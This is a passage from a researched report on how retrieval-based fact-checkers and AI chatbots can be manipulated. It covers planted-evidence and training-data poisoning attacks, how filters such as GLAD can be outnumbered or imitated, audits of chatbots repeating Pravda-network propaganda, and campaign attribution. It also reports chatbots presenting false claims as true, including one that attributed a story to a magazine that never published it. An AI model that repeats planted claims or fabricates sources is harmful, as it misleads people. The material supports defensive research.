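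Many of the wrong answers were near misses, such as "half true" instead of "false", but altering one of the three documents nearly halved the number of exactly correct verdicts. Resistance to prompt injection gave little protection against altered facts. With one of the methods, GPT-5.4 judged 43% of the claims correctly when all three documents contained instructions on what to answer, but only 6% when all three contained altered facts.

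### Planting sentences in a checker's training evidence

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) studies a less direct attack, which targets the evidence a checker learns from. The checker uses embeddings to find sentences related to a claim. A classifier trained on claims with known verdicts then assigns a label based on those sentences. The study uses two existing datasets, RAWFC with three labels and LIAR-RAW with six.

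A language model wrote five fluent, misleading sentences for every training claim. For a true claim, the model might write that official records contain no evidence of it. For a false claim, it might write that several investigations have confirmed it. The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the training evidence in the RAWFC dataset and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but they filled up to 35.2% of the places in the search results. A collection of hundreds of thousands of sentences may contain only a few that closely match a given claim, so five planted ones can take up a large share of the results.

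Qazi and colleagues measured the damage with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate ÷ (precision + true-positive rate)

Suppose 120 claims are false and a checker labels 100 claims false, 60 of them correctly. Its precision for that label is 0.6, its true-positive rate is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.55. When there are several labels, researchers usually average the scores.

In the worst case, on LIAR-RAW, the attack reduced F1 from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 46.9%. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17, so the checker was weak before the attack and no better than guessing after it. These F1 scores come from one training run, but averages over five runs also fell by about half. On RAWFC the drop was between 1% and 15%, and scores varied between repeated runs by about as much as the average drop.

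Qazi and colleagues planted sentences only in the training evidence, and the checker searched a clean collection during testing. Their result therefore concerns data poisoning and does not show how often a planted page would mislead a finished checker that retrieved it. In training, false claims came with confident support and true claims with confident denials, so the classifier may have learned to count support against a claim and denials in its favour. That would explain why it did badly on honest evidence in testing, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

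### A filter that trusts the majority

Qazi and colleagues also built a defence, GLAD, which removes sentences that fit poorly with the others. It starts with the 20 sentences that best match the claim and gives each two suspicion scores. The first is based on embeddings and is high when a sentence's meaning is far from that of the other 19. For the second, GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by wording, treats the largest group as trustworthy, and gives a high score to sentences that are unlike that group or belong to a small one. It then averages the two scores and discards the ten most suspicious sentences.

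The researchers report how much of the lost performance a defence restores:

recovery = (F1 with the defence − F1 under attack) ÷ (clean F1 − F1 under attack)

In one set of LIAR-RAW runs, the attack cut the score from 0.266 to 0.133, and GLAD raised it to 0.239, recovering about 80% of the loss. With the other embedding model, GLAD recovered 73%. The RAWFC figures, 72% and 139%, mean much less because the attack did so little damage there. GLAD barely changed the scores when there was no attack, so a tool maker could leave it on.

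GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences that the search had found, but discarding ten of the 20 sentences at random would already have removed about half. The attacker in this test did not know about the filter. Qazi and colleagues point out that an attacker who did could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

The more basic problem is the assumption that most of the retrieved evidence is honest. The table shows what happens to the embedding score when that assumption is false. Its figures are based on assumed cosine similarities of 0.7 between two honest passages, 0.8 between two planted passages (higher because the same people wrote them), and 0.5 between an honest passage and a planted one.

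| Planted passages among 20 | Honest passage's average similarity to the rest | Planted passage's average similarity to the rest | Passages left after removing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 10 honest |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1 honest, 9 planted |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 10 planted |

With nine planted passages, this score already marks the honest majority as suspicious. GLAD's wording score might still protect those passages, because they would probably form the largest group. With 16 planted passages, both scores favour the attacker. In a data void, for example, a search might find four passages from the council's minutes, the contract and a local newspaper, and 16 from the campaign's websites. The filter would then remove all four honest passages and leave the model with only the campaign's version.

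In Qazi and colleagues' attack tests, planted sentences never made up more than 35.2% of the retrieved evidence, so GLAD was not tested against a larger share. Fact2Fiction produced a larger share in DEFAME's retrieved evidence, even though planted material made up only 1% of the collection.

He and colleagues tested a filter that makes the opposite assumption, that planted texts resemble one another. It divides the retrieved passages into two groups and removes the one whose members are more alike. This cut Fact2Fiction's success rate at the 1% budget to about 26% against both checkers. But a related filter, RAGDefender, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences in Qazi and colleagues' tests. Honest passages can also be very similar, for instance when twenty newspapers print the same agency report. Agreement can be reassuring or suspicious depending on who wrote the passages, which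 similarity scores cannot show.

### Separate judgements and lists of trusted sources

Another way to limit the effect of planted evidence is to have the model read the retrieved passages in small groups. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes that the model answer separately for each group, so that a planted passage can affect only its own group's answer. Software then combines the answers.

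Lu and Zhang tested this and two other defences on 500 forecasting questions, using 17.4 million news articles. Their programs predict events instead of checking facts and use small open models, but they search for, rank and judge evidence much as fact-checking tools do. The table shows how often planted articles moved a forecast across 50% in the attacker's direction.

| Defence | Planted articles | Forecasts reversed |
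|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 56% |
| None | 5 | 74% |
| Judging each article separately | 1 | 18% |
| Judging each article separately | 5 | 52% |
| List of 2,000 common publishers | 5, from unlisted publishers | 14% |
| List of 2,000 common publishers | 5, falsely naming a listed publisher | 77% |
| Filter for predictable text | 5, with more varied wording | 67% |

The attack's own effect is smaller than these percentages. About 12% of forecasts flipped when the researchers reran the program unchanged, and five balanced articles flipped 30% in the same direction as the attack.

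Separate judgements worked well against one planted article but poorly against five. The program typically took the median of about seven forecasts, so five planted articles could decide the result. Voting has the same weakness. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested majority voting on 611 yes-or-no questions for which a web search returned conflicting pages. It was right about 80% of the time, but answering "no" to every question would have done about as well, because "no" was the correct answer to 486 of them.

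The publisher list completely blocked unknown websites but failed when the same articles carried a listed publisher's name. A tool should therefore check the web address it downloaded a page from, or use a feed signed by the publisher, and ignore any statement of origin on the page itself. Even then, a list of common publishers would probably leave out Aldmouth's council and local newspaper, which have the best evidence about the contract.

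Ranking sources by credibility causes similar problems. When Ge and colleagues used expert ratings to rank credible sources higher, accuracy fell by two to four percentage points for all three models they tested. An obscure page may have the answer when a respected national newspaper has nothing useful on the question. Showing the model a description of each source when it answered worked better, but the simplest version raised accuracy by only about one or two points.

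Schlichtkrull found a much larger benefit in 60 invented cases. Without help, 19 models passed on between 62% and 98% of the misleading documents they received. With a warning about the source, the range fell to 0% to 50%, and with both a warning and a fact-check it was 0% to 32%. This test was easier than Ge and colleagues' because each case had only one document and the experimenter supplied the warning, whereas a real tool would have to identify which sources need one.

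### Sites that imitate fact-checkers

Schlichtkrull also recommends searching databases of earlier fact-checks, because false claims are often repeated. The stand-in checker that Ou and colleagues used correctly judged 90.5% of the original claims, which they attribute to its finding professional fact-checks of the same claims. But a tool that relies on such articles gives people a reason to publish fake ones.

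Russia has had imitation fact-checkers for years. The best known, War on Fakes, appeared at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Polskie Radio cites the technology company Logically as finding that the project had 20 million views and half a million subscribers within a week. Logically also identified one of the people behind it as Timofey Vasiliev, a Russian television host who had worked for ANO Dialog, a state-funded organisation that manages digital communication for the Russian authorities. According to Res Publica, the project accused Ukrainians of war crimes that Russian troops had committed.

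*Fake Russian fact-checkers spread propaganda about the war in Ukraine* (Anastasovska, 2023) notes that the site named no authors and gave no contact details. Its creators described themselves only as administrators of non-political Telegram channels. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes the wider tactic as copying the language, format and process of real fact-checking, and gives the state media site FakeCheck as another example.

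DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that Russia's foreign ministry presented the Global Fact-Checking Network in April 2025. Its name closely imitates that of the International Fact-Checking Network, which had 179 active members and requires them to meet standards of transparency, independence and method. Shepparton News reports that the Russian network listed 26 experts, many of them prominent commentators aligned with the Kremlin.

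These reports are about propaganda aimed at people, and none describes an automated checker that adopted one of the sites' verdicts. The risk to a tool is still easy to see. An imitation fact-check names the claim, gives a clear verdict and cites evidence, which makes it a near-perfect match for a search query. A model that has learned to trust this format could give it more weight than an ordinary news article. (How often public AI assistants repeat propaganda from the web is a separate question.)

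A tool can reduce the risk of manipulation by accepting fact-checks only from the verified web addresses of organisations that meet a published standard, such as the International Fact-Checking Network's code. This would exclude some good fact-checkers who never joined. It also works only for claims that a member has already checked, which may not include a rumour about the Aldmouth reservoir.

### Tracing copies and answering "not enough evidence"

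Counting original sources instead of pages would remove much of the advantage of publishing in bulk. If six websites all rely on the same bill of sale, they provide one piece of evidence, however many passages the search returns. Lu and Zhang recommend this kind of check, which requires independent sources to support a claim. Wang and colleagues have not tested their dataset as a defence, but it could help researchers develop such a check because it links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers and merges duplicates.

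Finding the origin of a claim is difficult when a language model has rewritten every page that repeats it. The tool can look for things that survive rewriting, such as the same photograph, witness or unusual figure. Someone running a careful campaign would invent a different witness for each site, but the witnesses' stories might then contradict one another.

Tracing sources to their origins also reduces the honest side's count. The minutes, the contract and the newspaper's summary of them may all come from the council, so the Aldmouth case could end up with one origin on each side. The right verdict on that evidence alone is "not enough evidence", but not every checker can give it. RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, the datasets used for GLAD, have no such label.

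A model may not use the "not enough evidence" label even when it is available. DEFAME and InFact could both give that answer or "conflicting evidence". When He and colleagues planted material that made up 1% of the collection, the checkers gave one of those answers in 13% and 19% of cases, and the opposite of the correct verdict in 42% and 46%. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which claims with too little real evidence to settle them were especially vulnerable to planted articles. If a model retrieves several confident pages and none that contradict them, it has little basis for withholding a verdict.

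The rule is safer if the software around the model enforces it. A tool could withhold a true or false rating unless the evidence comes from two independent origins or includes one official record from a verified address. The six websites would then not be enough to confirm the sale, even if the model accepted all of them as accurate.

When a tool can withhold a verdict, someone who wants to discredit an accurate article about the maintenance contract no longer has to get it rated false. They can try to create enough apparent conflict for the tool to withhold its verdict. Attacks that make honest evidence harder to find can have the same effect. A bare "not enough evidence" beside an accurate article might make readers doubt it, so the tool should also list what it found and what is missing. In Aldmouth, the missing item is the official record of who owns the land, which an analyst can request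 without relying on a search engine.

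## How often a polluted web changes what AI systems answer

Several groups have tested AI assistants on the live web, where a search engine must return a planted page before the assistant can read it. The assistants were general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that can search the web before answering. The groups asked them about disputed events and counted how often the answers went wrong. Their headline figures range from 5% to about 70%, mainly because they asked different questions and counted different things.

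### The Pravda network

Most of these audits concern Russian material, and several concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea that the EU sanctioned the following year, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The sites repost Russian state media and Telegram channels in many languages. Their articles total more than 3.7 million, according to DFRLab's *The Pravda network*.

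NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, made the network famous. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the company concluded that the operators publish to change what AI models answer rather than to persuade human readers. Researchers call this LLM (large language model) grooming. It can work by data poisoning, if the pages get into a model's training text, or by retrieval poisoning, if an assistant finds them in a search.

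The evidence for this intention is indirect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) judges that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape models' answers. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many companies use for training, and saw signs that models had learned from them. But an archive that copies much of the web would probably contain the pages whatever their purpose. NewsGuard also points to John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea existed by then, but not that Tigerweb was acting on it. NewsGuard quoted him when announcing a service that protects AI companies from such operations, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. The sites would also be useful without any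 AI, because they let sanctioned Russian outlets reach foreign audiences again.

Documents that leaked in 2026 are more explicit, but they concern a different operation. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), an investigation by Delfi Estonia and the reporting network OCCRP, describes files that point to the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian PR firm. One file, "Projects 2026", lists an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany, with over 200,000 pages already in its database. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) adds that the plan was to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another proposal was to copy Wikipedia for Armenian readers, see which pages attracted the most visitors, and insert Russia-friendly passages into those.

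The files are probably genuine. Baker and Bengani used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. But Laine and colleagues point out that many of the files have no clear author. The reporting also does not connect the German project to any chatbot answer. The agency reports to the officials who approve its funding, so it has a strong incentive to exaggerate the size of its projects. A database of 200,000 pages may include many that nobody has published.

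At least one Russian operation has stated in writing that it wants to influence AI models. It is reasonable to infer the same intention from what the Pravda network publishes.

### What the audits asked and counted

The most quoted figure still comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which asked ten leading chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

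A group of academics then tried to find out why chatbots use the network. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argues that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. On 22 April 2025, the academics asked four chatbots 13 questions, five of them NewsGuard's, eight times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

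*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test of five models by the British think tank Demos. Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The models supported or amplified the narratives in 16.6% of answers and rejected or debunked them in 52%.

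In a larger comparison, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question for each of 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the claims roughly three quarters of the time. NPR gave full credit only if an answer challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

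The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the disinformation risk of news sites, looked for the hardest questions. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. On contested or false claims about these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

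By contrast, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga asked four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports that 34.6% of their answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

The largest audit is Greene and Shapiro (2026), *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. Their software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even on questions about the propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers aligned with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower still on ordinary questions.

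| Audit | Questions | Systems and answers | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeated the claim | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 on Kremlin claims, in English | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from one fake organisation, in English, German and French | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
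| NPR, August 2026 | 30 on claims from three states, in English | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | Failed to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election, in three languages | 4 assistants, 18,263 answers | Cited a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6% |
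| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 on propaganda and news about Ukraine | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Aligned with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The older results provide little evidence about today's models, and some of the newer ones may also become outdated quickly. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. A buyer who reruns published audit questions may therefore be measuring fixes made for those specific questions.

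### Citing, repeating and endorsing

An assistant may reject a claim from a Russian state site that it cites, or repeat a false claim without citing a source. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four (1%) used it to support disinformation. Most of the others either warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. About a third of them presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports", which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

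The Latvian figures do not conflict with Greene and Shapiro's if citing a source is distinguished from endorsing its claims. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers were generally factual despite their sources. For example, an assistant could cite the news agency TASS, a hostile-state source, for the date of an election and still give the correct date. Such a citation can still do harm because the assistants rarely told voters that the source belonged to a state, and a reader who follows the link will find other material besides the date.

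The same goes for a figure from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes its finding that state-aligned propaganda "appeared in 57 percent of responses" about global conflicts. FDD counted citations, including citations of state media from Qatar and Turkey, so the figure does not mean that 57% of the answers were propaganda.

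GDI's 70% needs a similar adjustment because it includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned against it, as a good fact-check does. GDI also reports what share of the answers repeating a claim presented it as true and what share added a warning, so readers can calculate how many of every 100 answers did each.

| In 100 answers about contested or false claims | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
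|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30 | 29 |
| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 42 | 14 |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8 | 23 |
| Presented it as true | 20 | 34 |

Claude and Mistral had almost the same headline rate, but Claude's answers included a warning three times as often, while Mistral's were far more likely to present the claim as fact or repeat it without comment.

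The Demos figure of 16.6% measures something between repetition and endorsement, because it includes answers that treated the fake organisation's reports as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% of answers dealt with the topic but did not mention that the source was under sanctions. Treating the combined 47.5% as a failure rate would count some accurate answers as failures.

NPR's stricter scoring moves its figure in the other direction. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and only in the sixth paragraph said that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count that as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped by then.

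These adjustments remove much, but not all, of the disagreement. Even on the strictest measure, GDI's models presented the claim as true in 20% and 34% of answers, compared with 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and under 10% in Greene and Shapiro's audit. GDI's rates are most likely higher because it chose only topics with almost no reliable coverage.

### Seeded on purpose or simply uncovered

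Some evidence suggests that the danger is confined to data voids. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, all 34 citations of Pravda sites came from questions so specific that the network's own articles were a close match, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. In Latvia, the Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile-state citations, and the citations did not increase before the election, as they might have if somebody had been flooding the web to influence it.

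An Armenian audit had an even more lopsided result. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested the free versions of four chatbots on seven false narratives in Armenian, Russian and English. Neutral questions produced only 12 wrong answers, 11 of them about a story that world-famous artists were criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The chatbots were wrong in 11 of 24 answers (46%) on that story, compared with about one in 144 on the other six combined.

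The campaign may not have caused those 11 answers. It had circulated fake videos of the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, but the mistaken answers quoted by Hovhannisyan and colleagues name other people, such as the singer Serj Tankian. In a data void, a model asked whether famous artists have criticised a politician may answer yes without evidence and supply names, even if no attacker has planted false claims.

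The case for a broader danger starts with training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that state-controlled media in the training data influence how models talk about politics. One of them has since repeated a memorisation test on newer models, as described on the website solomonmg. Given the first half of a phrase from state-coordinated media, the newer models supplied the second half much more often than the older ones did. They also remembered ordinary web text better, so the improvement was not specific to propaganda. Still, a bigger, more capable model does not automatically retain less state media.

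State media also have an advantage in searches on any topic, even well-covered ones. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that quality newspapers tend to put their articles behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, while state outlets make theirs freely available. Hostile pages can also reach a model through more reputable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to the network in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, which an assistant might treat as more reliable than the original site.

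The sites that Demos studied seem to have been built for machines to read. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the research, reports that 437 different links carried the fake organisation's material, which made one source look like many. He also reports that 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers take unlimited text. This is weaker evidence that the sites were built for machines, since plenty of ordinary websites don't limit crawlers either. Generative engine optimisation, a growing industry that Miller points to, helps companies get their products into AI answers, and anyone could hire the same skills for political purposes.

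Seeding and data voids are compatible explanations. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that if grooming worked, the network's pages should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But a sensible propagandist would target questions that nobody else has answered. The easiest way to create such a question is to invent an event, because no honest journalist will have covered it. GDI's example is the supposed Russian capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which was reported on state-aligned sites and almost nowhere else. Riddle, an analysis site, also sees no contradiction between the academics' findings and NewsGuard's, since false stories do well on obscure topics until somebody rebuts them.

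To show that planted pages caused an answer, researchers would have to remove the pages and ask again. GDI tried something close to this by blocking a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). Perhaps other sites had copied the claim, or the wording of the question suggested it. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it shows that Claude can still agree with a false claim when the listed sites are blocked.

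On balance, the evidence suggests that hostile sources lead assistants to assert false claims mainly in data voids, where little reliable information is available. However, the influence of these sources does not appear to be limited to data voids, because the Latvian assistants cited them most often on well-documented topics.

### Why the language of the question matters

Russian-speaking voters in Latvia were almost nine times as likely as Latvian speakers to get an answer with a hostile-state source. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute this more to how assistants choose sources in Russian than to any coordinated interference. The problem also occurred during Sweden's 2026 election, when 20.9% of Russian-language answers had such a source, although Latvia's Russian-language media made it worse there.

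Latvian had the lowest rate of the three languages, less than half that of English, although small languages are often assumed to be the most exposed. Who publishes in a language probably matters more than its size. Few hostile-state outlets compete for Latvian readers, while the Russian state dominates much of the media in Russian. Baker and Bengani quote Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, who worries that AI companies have too few specialists in small languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data, which may be true of some of them.

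According to NPR, the study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the researchers saw the same tendency in other countries with little media freedom.

Choosing a model made for the community in question is not a reliable remedy. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four open models that developers had adapted from a common base for different languages. They asked the models about ten contested wartime narratives, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the results show that a builder cannot infer a model's behaviour from its intended audience.

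### When the results apply to an analysis tool

All of these audits tested general assistants or the models behind them, not disinformation-analysis tools. The results apply most directly to a tool that sends a claim to the same model, lets it search the same web, and publishes the model's verdict. They apply less well to a tool that accepts evidence only from verified addresses or requires evidence from independent origins before it rates a claim.

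OpenAI objected to the Demos audit, saying that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers through its API and had since been retired. Mistral also objected, distinguishing its raw models from its finished assistant, which has extra reasoning built in. Both are fair points about what the public sees. But the maker of an analysis tool is a developer using an API, often with a small, cheap model, so the Demos results may be more relevant to them than tests of the public chatbots.

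A tool also faces harder questions than most users ask. Greene and Shapiro's low rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine are reassuring for the public, whereas an analyst's questions are mostly about rumours, and new rumours tend to start in data voids. The effect on the error rate is easy to estimate:

overall error rate = share of claims in data voids × error rate there + share of other claims × error rate there

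Suppose a model presents false claims as true 34% of the time in data voids, as Mistral Large did in GDI's test, and 1% of the time elsewhere. If 5% of the questions fall in data voids, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.34 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.7%. If 60% of the claims given to a tool using the same model fall in data voids, the rate is about 21%. A vendor could therefore quote 2.7% in good faith to a buyer whose own use will produce a rate of 21%.

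The wording of a tool's own instructions also affects how often propaganda appears in the answers. In the Armenian audit, propaganda appeared in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions, 4.2% of answers to questions with a false premise, and 53.3% of answers to prompts that asked the chatbot to write in a role, such as that of a pro-Russian analyst. A tool might use a similar prompt for a legitimate reason, such as asking a model to set out a narrative as its supporters see it so that an editor can understand it. The software should keep that text out of the step that rates the claim, and label it clearly if it appears in a report.

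A member of the public gains little from a Pravda article, but an analyst may need it to see what the network is spreading. An analysis tool should therefore collect such pages as material to analyse but not use them as evidence. A single blocklist for both purposes would hide the campaign from analysts.

### Handling several languages and thin coverage

A builder should make the tool search in more than one language. To check a Russian-language rumour about a Latvian election, for example, it should also search in Latvian and English and compare the results. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunk was in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised it for him. If the answers differ by language, the tool should show an analyst the sources for each answer instead of averaging the verdicts.

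Rankings can help narrow the choice of model. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes the Estonian Language Institute's ranking of dozens of models. Relying on a single ranking is risky, because the best model in Greene and Shapiro's results depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with them. For a tool that rates claims, correction and alignment matter more than citation, and the builder needs separate figures for each language the tool's users work in.

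A company that trains its own model can also filter the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing sanctioned sites, the Pravda network, and Russian-language material on certain topics. The reasoning is that Russian law suppresses other views on those topics, so pages about them mostly reflect the state's view. Filtering by topic probably also discards some honest Russian-language reporting, and it does not affect what the model later finds in a search.

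Tools need to answer differently when a topic has little coverage. Asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found reports only in Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. That is about the best answer anyone can give in a data void. A builder can make this format standard by requiring the tool to state who first made the claim, who has independently confirmed it, and who would be expected to report it if it were true. For example, if a foreign company really had bought Aldmouth's reservoir, the local newspaper and the company's own accounts should mention it.

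The tool should also keep its own record of every page the model reads. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so a list of cited links would have missed some of the sources. Asking the same question several times helps because the answers can vary. Mistral's answers to eight identical questions about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as a fact. But a few repeats may not be enough. If a model asserts a false claim in a quarter of its runs, there is a 42% chance that the claim won't appear in any of three runs.

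Coverage of a rumour improves as journalists and fact-checkers publish their work, so a verdict from the first day should have an expiry date. Fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks enter the training data, according to research by Morgan Wack and others reported by NPR. A tool that searches the web can benefit as soon as a fact-check is online, but only if it checks the claim again. In Aldmouth, that could mean repeating the search every few hours until the local newspaper has published the contract.

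## Attributing a campaign and publishing the finding

Once the local newspaper has published the contract, an analyst can report that the Aldmouth council did not sell the reservoir. A more dramatic report would add that a hidden network spread the rumour, that a foreign government runs the network, and that the campaign turned residents against the council. These are four separate conclusions, and proving one does little to prove another. For example, the rumour being false is weak evidence that a hidden network spread it, because sincere people often spread false stories and hidden networks sometimes spread true ones.

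| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What an attacker can stage |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Records or witnesses independent of the people spreading it | Forged documents, planted pages, invented witnesses |
| The accounts are coordinated | More similarity than comparable genuine users show | Copycat accounts, ready-made protest texts |
| A named actor runs them | Payments, contracts, platform login records | Language, names, working hours, apparent location, claims of responsibility |
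| The campaign had an effect | A change in what real people believed or did, compared with what would have happened anyway | Views, likes, followers, the operators' own success reports |

The comparison in the last row is rarely available. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026) reviews the research for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.) The review notes that almost a century of work on political communication suggests its effects are usually limited, so an analyst who reports a large effect needs unusually good evidence.

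### From a network to a named actor

Microsoft and the NATO centre both use a framework from Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022). It divides the evidence into technical traces, such as domain registrations and IP addresses; behaviour, such as posting patterns; and context, such as the content of the posts and who stands to benefit. Some of this evidence is open to anyone, some belongs to platforms, and some is classified.

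Operators can stage any of the three kinds of evidence. They can hide their location behind proxies and copy another group's habits. Contextual evidence is weaker still, because several countries often share the same goals. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns that analysts have seen one country design a campaign or persona to look like another's.

Attributions also vary in precision. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels. An analyst may know only which country the operators work from. Better evidence might connect them to an organisation, such as an army, without showing whether the work was official policy. Contracts might show that the organisation acted for a government, and occasionally an investigation identifies the individuals and the authority they worked under. Headlines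 tend to present the lowest level as the highest, so that "accounts based in Russia" becomes "the Kremlin".

Conspicuous clues need particular care. Suppose fifty reservoir accounts have foreign words in their profiles. Perhaps a foreign state runs them, or perhaps a supporter of the council set them up to discredit the protest. Before looking at the profiles, the analyst thought the foreign state three times as likely. A state that wants its accounts to pass as local might leave such words in 10% of the time, while somebody staging a foreign operation might do so 90% of the time. The odds in favour of the foreign state become:

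3 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.33

The false flag is now three times as likely as the foreign state. But some operators are careless, like the one who left ChatGPT's refusals in the fox8 posts. If foreign operators fail to remove such words half the time, the odds are 3 × (0.50 ÷ 0.90), or about 1.7, in favour of the foreign state. The answer depends on how careless the analyst thinks the operators are, which is a poor basis for accusing a government. A payment record would be much stronger evidence, because few people staging a false flag could produce a convincing one.

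### Project Birmingham

In December 2017 Alabama held a special election for the US Senate. Roy Moore, the Republican, faced accusations that he had pursued teenage girls when he was a prosecutor. During the campaign, thousands of Russian-looking accounts suddenly began following him on Twitter. The New York Post reported, "Roy Moore flooded with fake Russian Twitter followers". Moore lost to the Democrat, Doug Jones, by 21,924 votes out of more than 1.3 million.

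A year later the New York Times obtained an internal report on a secret project to help Jones. Jones (2019) attached the newspaper's articles and one from the Washington Post to a letter asking the Federal Election Commission to investigate. The project's operators had written that they "orchestrated an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was amplifying Moore's campaign. They took credit for "radicalizing Democrats with a Russian bot scandal" and cited the press coverage as proof.

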